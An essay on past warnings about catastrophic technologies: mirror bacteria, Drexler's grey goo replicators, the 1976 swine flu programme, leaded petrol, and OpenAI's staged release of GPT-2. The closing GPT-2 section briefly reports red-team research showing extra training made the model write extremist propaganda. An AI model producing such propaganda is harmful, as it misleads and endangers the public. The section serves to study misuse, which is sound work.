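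Some of the authors had themselves been working towards mirror cells, as Berg had been working with SV40. Two months later, scientists returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar, where they discussed mirror life. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the question. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who says nearly everyone in the field agrees.

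The new warning proposed stricter limits than Berg's. The 1974 letter proposed a pause until scientists had assessed the hazards, and scientists at Asilomar ended the pause by relying on weakened strains. The 2024 group said nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. The group did not accept built-in weaknesses as a sufficient safeguard, because they might fail and someone else could build a version without them.

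Experiments can also settle less about mirror life than they could about recombinant DNA. Martin and Rowe could put polyoma, a tumour virus, into *E. coli* and feed the bacteria to mice because both organisms already existed. Scientists can test how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules, but an experiment equivalent to the polyoma one would require the organism that the group wants nobody to make. The warning is therefore untested and may remain so for a long time. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

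That distance makes it easy to give up mirror bacteria now, but harder to decide which earlier steps to stop. Mirror molecules may make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of the tools for producing them in quantity, such as a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also bring a mirror cell closer. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want to ban or at least heavily restrict such research, while others who work on mirror molecules have objected that broad limits would block useful chemistry.

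Molecular biologists raised the alarm about spliced *E. coli* in 1974, but it proved harmless for three reasons. The K-12 strain was feeble, the body could fight it because it was still an ordinary bacterium, and genes already moved between species in nature. Only the first reason could apply to a mirror bacterium. An early one would probably grow poorly, since it could not digest much of the food that other bacteria live on. The 2024 group replied that some common nutrients have no handedness, and that a laboratory could engineer a mirror bacterium to use others.

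## Grey goo: self-replicating nanomachines that were never built

A similar warning about machines predates the one about mirror bacteria. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines smaller than a living cell that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter, and warned that any that escaped might consume the living world. Forty years later nobody has built such a machine, so the warning remains untested.

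### The scenario and its arithmetic

Drexler wrote mainly about a proposed device called an assembler, which would build things by bonding atoms one or a few at a time, following instructions on a molecular tape. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything large enough to see, so he wanted assemblers to begin by building more assemblers.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's calculation. A replicator made of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms a second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as quickly as a bacterium. Because each copy would also make copies, the population would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours, compared with only 36 copies if the first machine alone made them.

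If the atoms are mostly carbon, each machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The population would weigh a tonne after 66 doublings, or roughly 18 hours. After 106 doublings, a little over 29 hours, it would weigh about as much as all the carbon in living things.

Anything that doubles without limit reaches numbers like these. Bacteria don't because they run out of food, and Drexler's imaginary replicators would soon have used up the chemicals in their bottle. He was warning about replicators that could feed themselves outdoors. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". People in the field called this the grey goo problem, because machines able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

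The book gave grey goo two paragraphs and a note, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets such as Omni magazine soon spread the idea. Drexler wrote that we could not afford "certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". Encyclopedia.pub therefore draws too sharp a contrast between his machines, which someone would have designed to eat the environment, and the popular version, in which machines gain that ability by accident.

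### Energy, materials and heat

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to work out how fast grey goo could spread. Robert Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, began with a machine that copied itself even faster than Drexler's. He estimated that the simplest workable replicator would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited food and perfect distribution, its descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours. He then considered what would slow them down.

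Nanomachines drifting at the average wind speed would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. An attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites, so distance would slow an accidental release much more than an attack.

**Materials and energy.** Rock contains very little carbon and almost no usable energy, so machines built largely of carbon would have to consume living things, which contain both. Living matter contains little of some other elements that the designs of the time used. A shortage of sulphur could make the machines copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly, though a better design might need less of it.

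**Heat.** Breaking up molecules and rebuilding them as machines releases heat, which Freitas thought was the most restrictive limit. He assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, several times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The last doubling would make half of the machines and so release half of the heat. The table gives the shortest time that doubling could take without raising the Earth's average surface temperature above a given level. His simplified model starts from 8°C.

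| Highest average temperature | Shortest last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | about 19 months |
| 27°C | about 4 months |
| 100°C | about 12 days |
| 727°C | about 6 hours |

Grey goo that destroyed the biosphere "in a matter of days" would therefore have to heat the planet to boiling point, and satellites would detect the heat long before that. To stay cool enough to avoid detection, the goo would have to take years, and plants would regrow in the meantime. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early detection and an effective defence.

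This offers limited reassurance, because the 100 megajoules is an assumption about machines nobody has designed. Drexler thought a thousandth of that might be possible in theory, which would shorten the 12 days to about a quarter of an hour. Freitas also considered solar-powered replicators that would float in the air and feed on carbon dioxide. Unless someone had developed better dust monitors, instruments measuring sunlight would detect these replicators only about three and a half hours before they blocked out the sunlight. The defences he proposed were mostly other nanomachines, which would have to be built in advance.

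He thought grey goo was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would be extremely hard to design. He still wanted an immediate international moratorium on building self-sufficient replicators out of non-biological parts.

### The alarm of 2000 to 2004

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in Wired magazine. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that a simple laboratory accident could cause grey goo, but Freitas's analysis a few weeks later made this look doubtful.

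Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere, and called instead for "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The precedent was awkward because the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme.

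Joy's essay made news because he was an industry leader. Markoff (2000) reported it on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale, and called Joy an "unlikely prophet". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny evolving robots, followed in 2002. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy with alerting campaign groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research until scientists had resolved the safety issues.

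In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo and wanted the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to look into it. The following year he wrote in The Independent on Sunday that he had never used the expression and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet. He was concerned that companies were developing nanotechnology faster than anyone was studying its ordinary risks, and he mentioned thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects.

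The British government had meanwhile asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology as a whole. Their report of July 2004 dealt with grey goo in an annex. The academies' working group found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It was much more concerned about nanoparticles, grains of material less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, which manufacturers already used in products such as sunscreen. Because nanoparticles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance, the working group wanted regulators to treat them as new chemicals.

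### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, believed Drexler's machines were impossible. His best-known attack was *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001. Its subheading gave "never" as the answer to how soon we would see such robots.

He had two objections. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an assembler would need several arms to control every atom around the site of a chemical reaction. The arms are made of atoms too, so there is no room for them all. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom will bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm will often be unable to release it in the right place.

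Drexler replied in an open letter published in 2003 by the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded. He wrote that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms with fingers. An assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react, as enzymes do in living cells.

The argument continued that December in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he raised the new objection that enzymes work in water, and a machine that works in water cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would work without a solvent, moving molecules along conveyors as a factory moves parts. Smalley thought this ignored how complicated real reactions are. He also accused Drexler of frightening children,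 and feared that talk of danger would make nanotechnology lose public support.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to a decisive experiment. Bacteria prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but they are built from soft materials in water. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Smalley's objections apply to mechanosynthesis (chemistry done by pushing molecules into place), not to self-replication in general. But Drexler's proposed replicators depended on mechanosynthesis, so they could not work if Smalley was right.

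Earlier in 2003, researchers in Osaka had used only the mechanical force of a microscope tip to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. This counts against the strongest form of the sticky fingers objection, that a tip could never release an atom where someone wanted it. But a replicator like Drexler's would have to place a billion atoms of several elements in a quarter of an hour, with hardly any mistakes.

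### Factories that cannot run wild

By then Drexler no longer saw small free-living machines as the way to manufacture things. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, had worked out an alternative in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), and in 2004 he and Drexler published the paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*.

A nanofactory would be a box that could sit on a desk. Inside, vast numbers of microscopic fabricators, all fixed in place, would each make a tiny part, and larger machines would join the parts into increasingly large blocks. The factory would need purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But none of its components could move about, feed on natural materials or evolve, so a fabricator that came loose would pose little danger.

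*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a report on the news site Phys.org, made this sound like a retraction, but Drexler still held that runaway replicators were "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". He and Phoenix had removed the commercial reason for building anything close to one, which makes an accident much less likely but doesn't stop someone from building one to do harm. They recommended banning dangerous replicators and thought that weapons made in nanofactories would be a bigger problem, because they would be easier to build and more attractive to governments. Drexler also said that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

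### Whether embarrassment redirected the research

Drexler's supporters believe that the grey goo scenario did lasting damage to their field, molecular manufacturing, which is the making of products with assemblers or nanofactories. They say that scientists seeking money for nanotechnology found the scenario so embarrassing that they disowned both it and the field.

There is some evidence for this. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* records that Smalley called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" in an official report on the social effects of nanotechnology, while speaking in support of the American government's new research programme. An article in The New Atlantis argued that lawmakers had voted for nanotechnology with Drexler's vision in mind, while the industry's advocates dismissed that vision and promoted products such as stain-resistant trousers.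 In 2003 the House of Representatives asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final law asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without a machine to place them.

But funders had other reasons to stay away. Many chemists thought Smalley was right, and ordinary nanomaterials offered results within a few years. The exclusion was also incomplete. The US National Research Council's 2006 study considered Drexler's proposals anyway, judged that nobody could yet predict how well such systems would work, and favoured experiments to find out. In 2008 a British research council funded a team at the University of Nottingham to test some of Freitas and Merkle's proposed reactions. Embarrassment probably lost the field some money and respectability, but nobody has shown that a working assembler would otherwise have been built.

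The second part of the complaint, that grey goo drew attention away from nanoparticles, is harder to believe. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* described the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles as the only issue in nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. Environmentalists, consumer groups and businesses all wanted research on these effects, and businesses wanted it because they feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food in Europe. In Britain, the publicity around Prince Charles may even have helped, since the inquiry that followed concentrated on nanoparticles. Research on their hazards might still have started sooner, or been better funded, if newspapers had never covered grey goo.

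### What would have to be built or shown

Joy's one testable prediction, made in 2000, was that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". The breakthrough did not come, which counts against his judgement of how fast the technology would develop. But its absence doesn't show that a free-living replicator would be harmless if somebody built one, so it isn't a reason to list grey goo among failed panics, as some articles do.

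The people who warned about grey goo can't take credit for its absence either. Governments adopted neither the moratorium Freitas proposed nor the relinquishment Joy called for. The Foresight Institute issued guidelines in 2000 against replicators that could survive in the wild, but no laboratory was close to building one. The warning could have prevented something only indirectly, if embarrassment over grey goo reduced funding for the research. Even then, it would have delayed a technology whose first steps nobody had mastered.

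As long as nobody builds a replicator, there can be no grey goo disaster, whether or not replicators are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a disaster therefore doesn't change the probability that replicators are dangerous. However, forty years without an assembler is some evidence that assemblers are hard to make, which should lower estimates of the chance of grey goo in the next few decades.

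To judge the warning, researchers would first have to show that mechanosynthesis can reliably build complicated three-dimensional objects, and then make a machine that builds a working copy of itself from chemicals they supply. That machine would still be far from grey goo, which would also have to find and break down raw material in the wild, shed its heat, and survive water, sunlight and microbes. If no redesign could overcome these later obstacles, grey goo would be a false alarm. It would also be a false alarm if one of the earlier steps were physically impossible, as Smalley thought he had proved.

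Some of this testing could be fairly safe. Freitas mentions a design called the broadcast architecture, in which replicators carry no instructions and act only on outside signals, so they stop copying when the signal stops. Researchers could put such machines in a sealed chamber with soil and leaves and measure how quickly they multiplied, much as the NIH team fed altered bacteria to mice. If the machines multiplied readily, and people then kept free-living versions from being built, grey goo would become a possible case of averted harm.

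## A false alarm and an ignored warning: swine flu in 1976 and leaded petrol

In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu pandemic that never came. Fifty years earlier it had let companies keep adding lead to petrol, although scientists had warned that the exhaust would poison the public. The scientists were right, and several generations of children grew up breathing leaded exhaust.

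### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with fevers and coughs. Martin Goldfield, the state's chief epidemiologist, bet the senior army doctor that they had flu. He won, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that a Harvard political scientist and a Harvard physician wrote for the health secretary who inherited the vaccination programme. Several samples contained the season's ordinary strain, A/Victoria. A few contained a virus that the state laboratory could not identify, and in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that it was swine flu. One of the recruits infected with swine flu had refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died.

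*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reviews the army's investigation, which found that the virus had hospitalised or killed 13 men. Blood tests suggested that it had infected about 230 recruits. None of the patients interviewed had been near a pig in the previous six months, so the virus was passing from person to person.

Experts had good reasons to worry. The virus had different surface proteins from the strains in circulation, and the last two changes of that kind, in 1957 and 1968, had each led to a pandemic. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

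Two theories also suggested that a pandemic was due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, had noticed that pandemics came eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. His article predicting another one appeared in The New York Times the same week that the CDC identified the virus. Other researchers thought that old strains came back after sixty or seventy years, once enough people had been born without immunity to them. Both theories had very little evidence behind them. Kilbourne's three dates give only two intervals, which could easily match by chance.

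### How a small chance became a strong possibility

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible and that, for once, there was time to make a vaccine before it began. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Nobody said so at the meeting because they regarded such numbers as personal judgement, not science. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that nobody there equated the virus with that of 1918 either.

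The forecast became more alarming as it moved up the government. Three days after the meeting David Sencer, the CDC's director, called a widespread epidemic a "strong possibility" in a memorandum that gave the 1918 death toll among its opening facts. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the 1918 toll because the population had doubled. The advisers' odds were for a pandemic of any kind. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and a pandemic had a 2% chance of being as deadly as 1918, then the chance of the disaster Mathews predicted was one in 2,500.

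In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme they had run. They say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it. The memorandum makes this account hard to accept.

President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked whether anyone objected. Nobody did, though one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then announced, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

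### The rejected stockpile

At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, had suggested making the vaccine and waiting for more evidence before using it. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. He also asked what evidence would make the government drop its preparations to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

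Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea of stockpiling the vaccine. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, and air travellers could carry flu across the country in that time. The CDC later estimated that a pandemic strain would spread widely in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two to three months. Officials also feared being blamed if people died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators.

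In June, Sabin changed his mind and began arguing for a stockpile. No swine flu had appeared anywhere since February, and trials had just shown that a single dose did not work well in children, who spread flu more than anyone else. He wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole neighbourhood in a day or two if the virus returned. The CDC replied that this was unworkable, and state officials said their plans were too far along to change.

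One state health commissioner claimed that his staff could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks. The actual campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people in its busiest week, and at that rate it would have needed more than seven months to vaccinate 200 million. But few people hurry to get a vaccine against a disease that nobody has, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast the campaign could have gone if people had been frightened.

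### Guillain-Barré syndrome

Vaccination should have started in the summer, but it didn't start until 1 October because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. The manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine until Congress made the government responsible for claims. Congress was reluctant but agreed in August, when an unknown illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia and looked for a few days as if it might be swine flu.

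By mid-December the programme had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign. Doctors in Minnesota and Alabama had reported that some patients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, soon after their injections. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the condition about eleven times as likely. The risk was still only about one in 105,000, and the risk of death was one in two million. Among 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives a similar figure of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

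People would have accepted that risk during a pandemic. With no swine flu anywhere, even a very rare injury was hard to justify, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

### Why the vaccine cannot take the credit

Unlike the people who repaired computers before 2000, the organisers of the swine flu programme could not plausibly claim to have prevented the disaster. Gaydos and colleagues conclude that the virus disappeared from Fort Dix in February 1976, nearly eight months before the first public vaccinations. Recruits who arrived at the end of that month never developed antibodies to it. Investigators who looked for the virus in the surrounding towns found only a different flu strain, A/Victoria.

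Swine flu did not spread among people even where few were vaccinated, apart from one unexplained case in Missouri. Delaware vaccinated about 80% of its adults, while New York City and Houston vaccinated only around 10%. Britain planned a programme for people at high risk and a small stockpile. Most other countries lacked the money or facilities to copy the American programme, and the southern hemisphere went through its winter flu season before the American campaign began.

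These places also cannot have benefited from their neighbours' precautions, as some did with Y2K, because there were none for most of 1976. Even at the end, about four in five Americans, including nearly all children, had not had the vaccine. The pandemic would therefore almost certainly not have come even if the government had done nothing.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong decision

No pandemic came, so the warning was a false alarm, but that does not settle whether the advisers were wrong. A quiet winter is consistent with a pandemic risk of 20% or less. Mathews, however, was wrong to write that the virus "will" kill a million people.

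Whether the government should have acted depends partly on how much damage a pandemic could have done. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review of supposed false alarms, counts swine flu as a real false alarm and reports that the 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. Suppose that a new pandemic would have been as bad, and that vaccination would have prevented half the damage. The expected savings would then have been 700 lives and $70 million if the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and 7,000 lives and $700 million if it was 20%. The programme's budget was $135 million, which would have been reasonable to spend in either case, given the lives it was likely to save on average.

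This calculation supports making the vaccine, but it does not show that the government had to decide in March to inject everyone with it. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have separated the two decisions from the start. The decision to make the vaccine had a deadline, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters. The decision to inject everyone could have waited until the vaccine was ready, and by then there was much more evidence.

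Suppose that the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that a pandemic virus would have had an 80% chance of appearing somewhere in the world by October. After a summer without cases, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to about 2%. The absence of cases was strong evidence because nobody had yet received the vaccine, so only the virus itself could explain it.

Officials had no way of taking this evidence into account. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but nobody had stated a probability that officials could lower. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials write down in advance what evidence would make them change course, as Alexander had asked in March.

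They conclude that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". Hansen and Tickner disagree. They say the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight, given the science of the time and the number of lives at stake. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defends immediate vaccination as the best use of the science available. Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at risk, but they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate.

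The case for acting was good in March but poor by October. Stockpiling the vaccine was risky because a fast pandemic might have spread before people could be vaccinated. But Alexander, Goldfield and Sabin all argued for waiting before anyone knew the outcome, so criticism of the decision to go ahead does not depend on hindsight.

### Why companies put lead in petrol

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work from each litre of fuel, but it can also make part of the mixture explode before the flame reaches it. This is called knock, and it wastes power and damages the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors who later helped to develop CFCs, discovered that tetraethyl lead prevented knock. This oily liquid breaks down in the cylinder into fine particles that interrupt the reactions that cause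 knock. About three grams per gallon was enough, and most of the lead came out of the exhaust.

Alcohol also prevented knock, as Midgley knew. But it took far more alcohol to do the job, and General Motors could not patent it.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five men died after working with tetraethyl lead, the additive in the fuel, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and more than thirty others fell ill. The liquid enters the body through the skin and lungs and damages the brain. Some of the men became so violent that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. Workers also died at General Motors and DuPont plants. New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

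These deaths proved that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to the people who made it, but did not show whether traces of lead in exhaust would hurt people in the street. Two scientists warned that they would. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust gases, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on poisoning at work, pointed out that a company could control lead dust inside a factory but nobody could control it outdoors.

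### The 1925 inquiry and Kehoe's standard of proof

The US surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, held a one-day conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had created to sell the lead additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no case of lead poisoning that it could blame on the fuel. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, provided that companies followed safety rules.

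The committee also said that its study had been too short to rule out harm that took longer to appear, and that the government should pay for further research as more people used the fuel. Congress never provided the money, so the research fell to the industry.

Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical adviser, ran most of it for the next forty years. He had told the 1925 conference that nobody should discard such a useful product because of opinions, and that the industry would give it up if someone showed that it caused actual harm. In 1998 the environmental chemist Jerome Nriagu called this the "show me the data" paradigm.

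The demand for proof of harm left the fuel on sale until critics could provide it, though the demand sounds reasonable, since people can imagine harm from any product. The critics had almost no data of their own, while Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont paid for Kehoe's laboratory. Kehoe looked for illness severe enough for a doctor to diagnose, and held that adults were safe with up to 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. He also argued that lead was natural in the human body, because he had found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. The villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes, so they were a poor guide to what was natural.

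In 1976 Sencer's staff felt bound to act against a pandemic because they could not rule one out. The government had started from the opposite assumption with leaded petrol, and felt free to do nothing because Kehoe's critics could not prove harm. In both cases officials set the burden of proof at the start and had no plan for revising their decision as evidence came in.

In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to measure the age of the Earth, challenged Kehoe's claim about natural levels. Lead from the air had kept contaminating Patterson's samples, and he calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as their distant ancestors. The people Kehoe used for comparison had also been exposed to lead, so their levels could not show what was natural.

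### What lead did to children

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of lead in baby teeth donated by children near Boston. Teeth store lead, so they show exposure over years. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, but after the researchers allowed for differences between families, those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, rated children with more lead as more easily distracted.

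Critics replied that poor children both breathe more lead and do worse on tests for other reasons. This is a serious objection to any single study, but later evidence made it much weaker. Monkeys given small doses of lead from birth also did worse on learning tests, and poverty could not explain their results. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children in total. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of another 1.9. The first few micrograms apparently do the most damage, at levels far below the one Kehoe considered safe.

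Few parents would notice a four-point difference in their own child's IQ, but lowering a population's average from 100 to 96 would nearly double the share of people who score below 70, from 2.3% to about 4.2%. Removing the lead is therefore an example of Rose's prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population does little for most of the people in it.

Children took in lead from old paint and from food in soldered cans as well as from petrol. But between 1976 and 1980 the average level in Americans' blood fell from about 15 to about 9 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in the amount of lead in petrol. As with ozone, the harm built up slowly, and scientists could compare the record of it with its supposed cause.

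Henderson and Hamilton were right that lead would spread and accumulate, and that people would be slow to notice. But they expected recognisable poisoning, and much of the damage was too subtle for any doctor in 1925 to detect. The committee's decision to allow the fuel is therefore easier to excuse than the government's failure to keep checking.

### The phase-out

American refineries began to sell unleaded petrol widely in the 1970s partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars used to clean their exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds, and Ethyl sued. On 19 March 1976, five days before Ford announced the flu programme, a federal appeals court ruled five to four that the agency could restrict lead because of the risk it posed, without first proving that exhaust had harmed anyone. The decision reversed the rule Kehoe had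 proposed half a century earlier.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. More than a hundred countries still used it in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign against it. Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021. Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

### A fiasco and a forgotten warning

Four days after the flu programme stopped, The New York Times ran an article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco", and the name lasted. Sencer lost his job within weeks. Newspapers had also reported the cost as $1.9 billion, the total of a larger spending bill, and Sencer and Millar say that the public kept believing that figure. When a different swine flu virus spread in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described the government's "overwrought reaction" of 1976 and raised the question of whether officials would repeat their mistakes.

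Some of the lessons people drew were useful. Health agencies watched much more closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome during the 2009 vaccinations because of what happened in 1976, as *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* explains. But the word "fiasco" covers the forecast, the decision to make a vaccine and the decision to inject it, and only the last was clearly a mistake.

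Leaded petrol has no comparable place in arguments about whether to heed experts. Specialists know the history well, and the European Environment Agency's collection that contains Hansen and Tickner's chapter has another on lead. Most people who remember the fuel think of it as pollution that governments eventually cleaned up, and have never heard that anyone objected at the start. The harm had no date and no identifiable victims, since nobody can show that a particular child lost four IQ points to lead. The harm also took more than fifty years to establish. Henderson died in 1944 and Hamilton in 1970, aged 101, when nearly all the petrol on sale in the United States still contained lead.

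## Early warnings about AI models: GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Warnings about AI models have a much shorter history than warnings about flu or petrol, but critics already describe them as a series of false alarms, often citing two episodes. In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, held back a text-writing program called GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. In 2024 forecasters warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) would disrupt elections around the world.

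### What OpenAI feared and what it withheld

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write new passages. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote something reasonable about half the time. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

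OpenAI feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords. It did not predict a catastrophe. Its announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", though people often recall that OpenAI described GPT-2 that way.

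OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. It released a technical paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the size. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the risks.

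In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It explained the last two steps in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It feared four kinds of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
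| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

### The evidence behind the full release

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse. The company divided possible abusers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It then monitored websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns.

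The team found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. These people seemed to know little about the technology, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. The team thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussions, so OpenAI's warning may have briefly drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. The monitoring could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals, and the team knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

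Research by OpenAI's partners was less reassuring. In one Cornell University test, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists.

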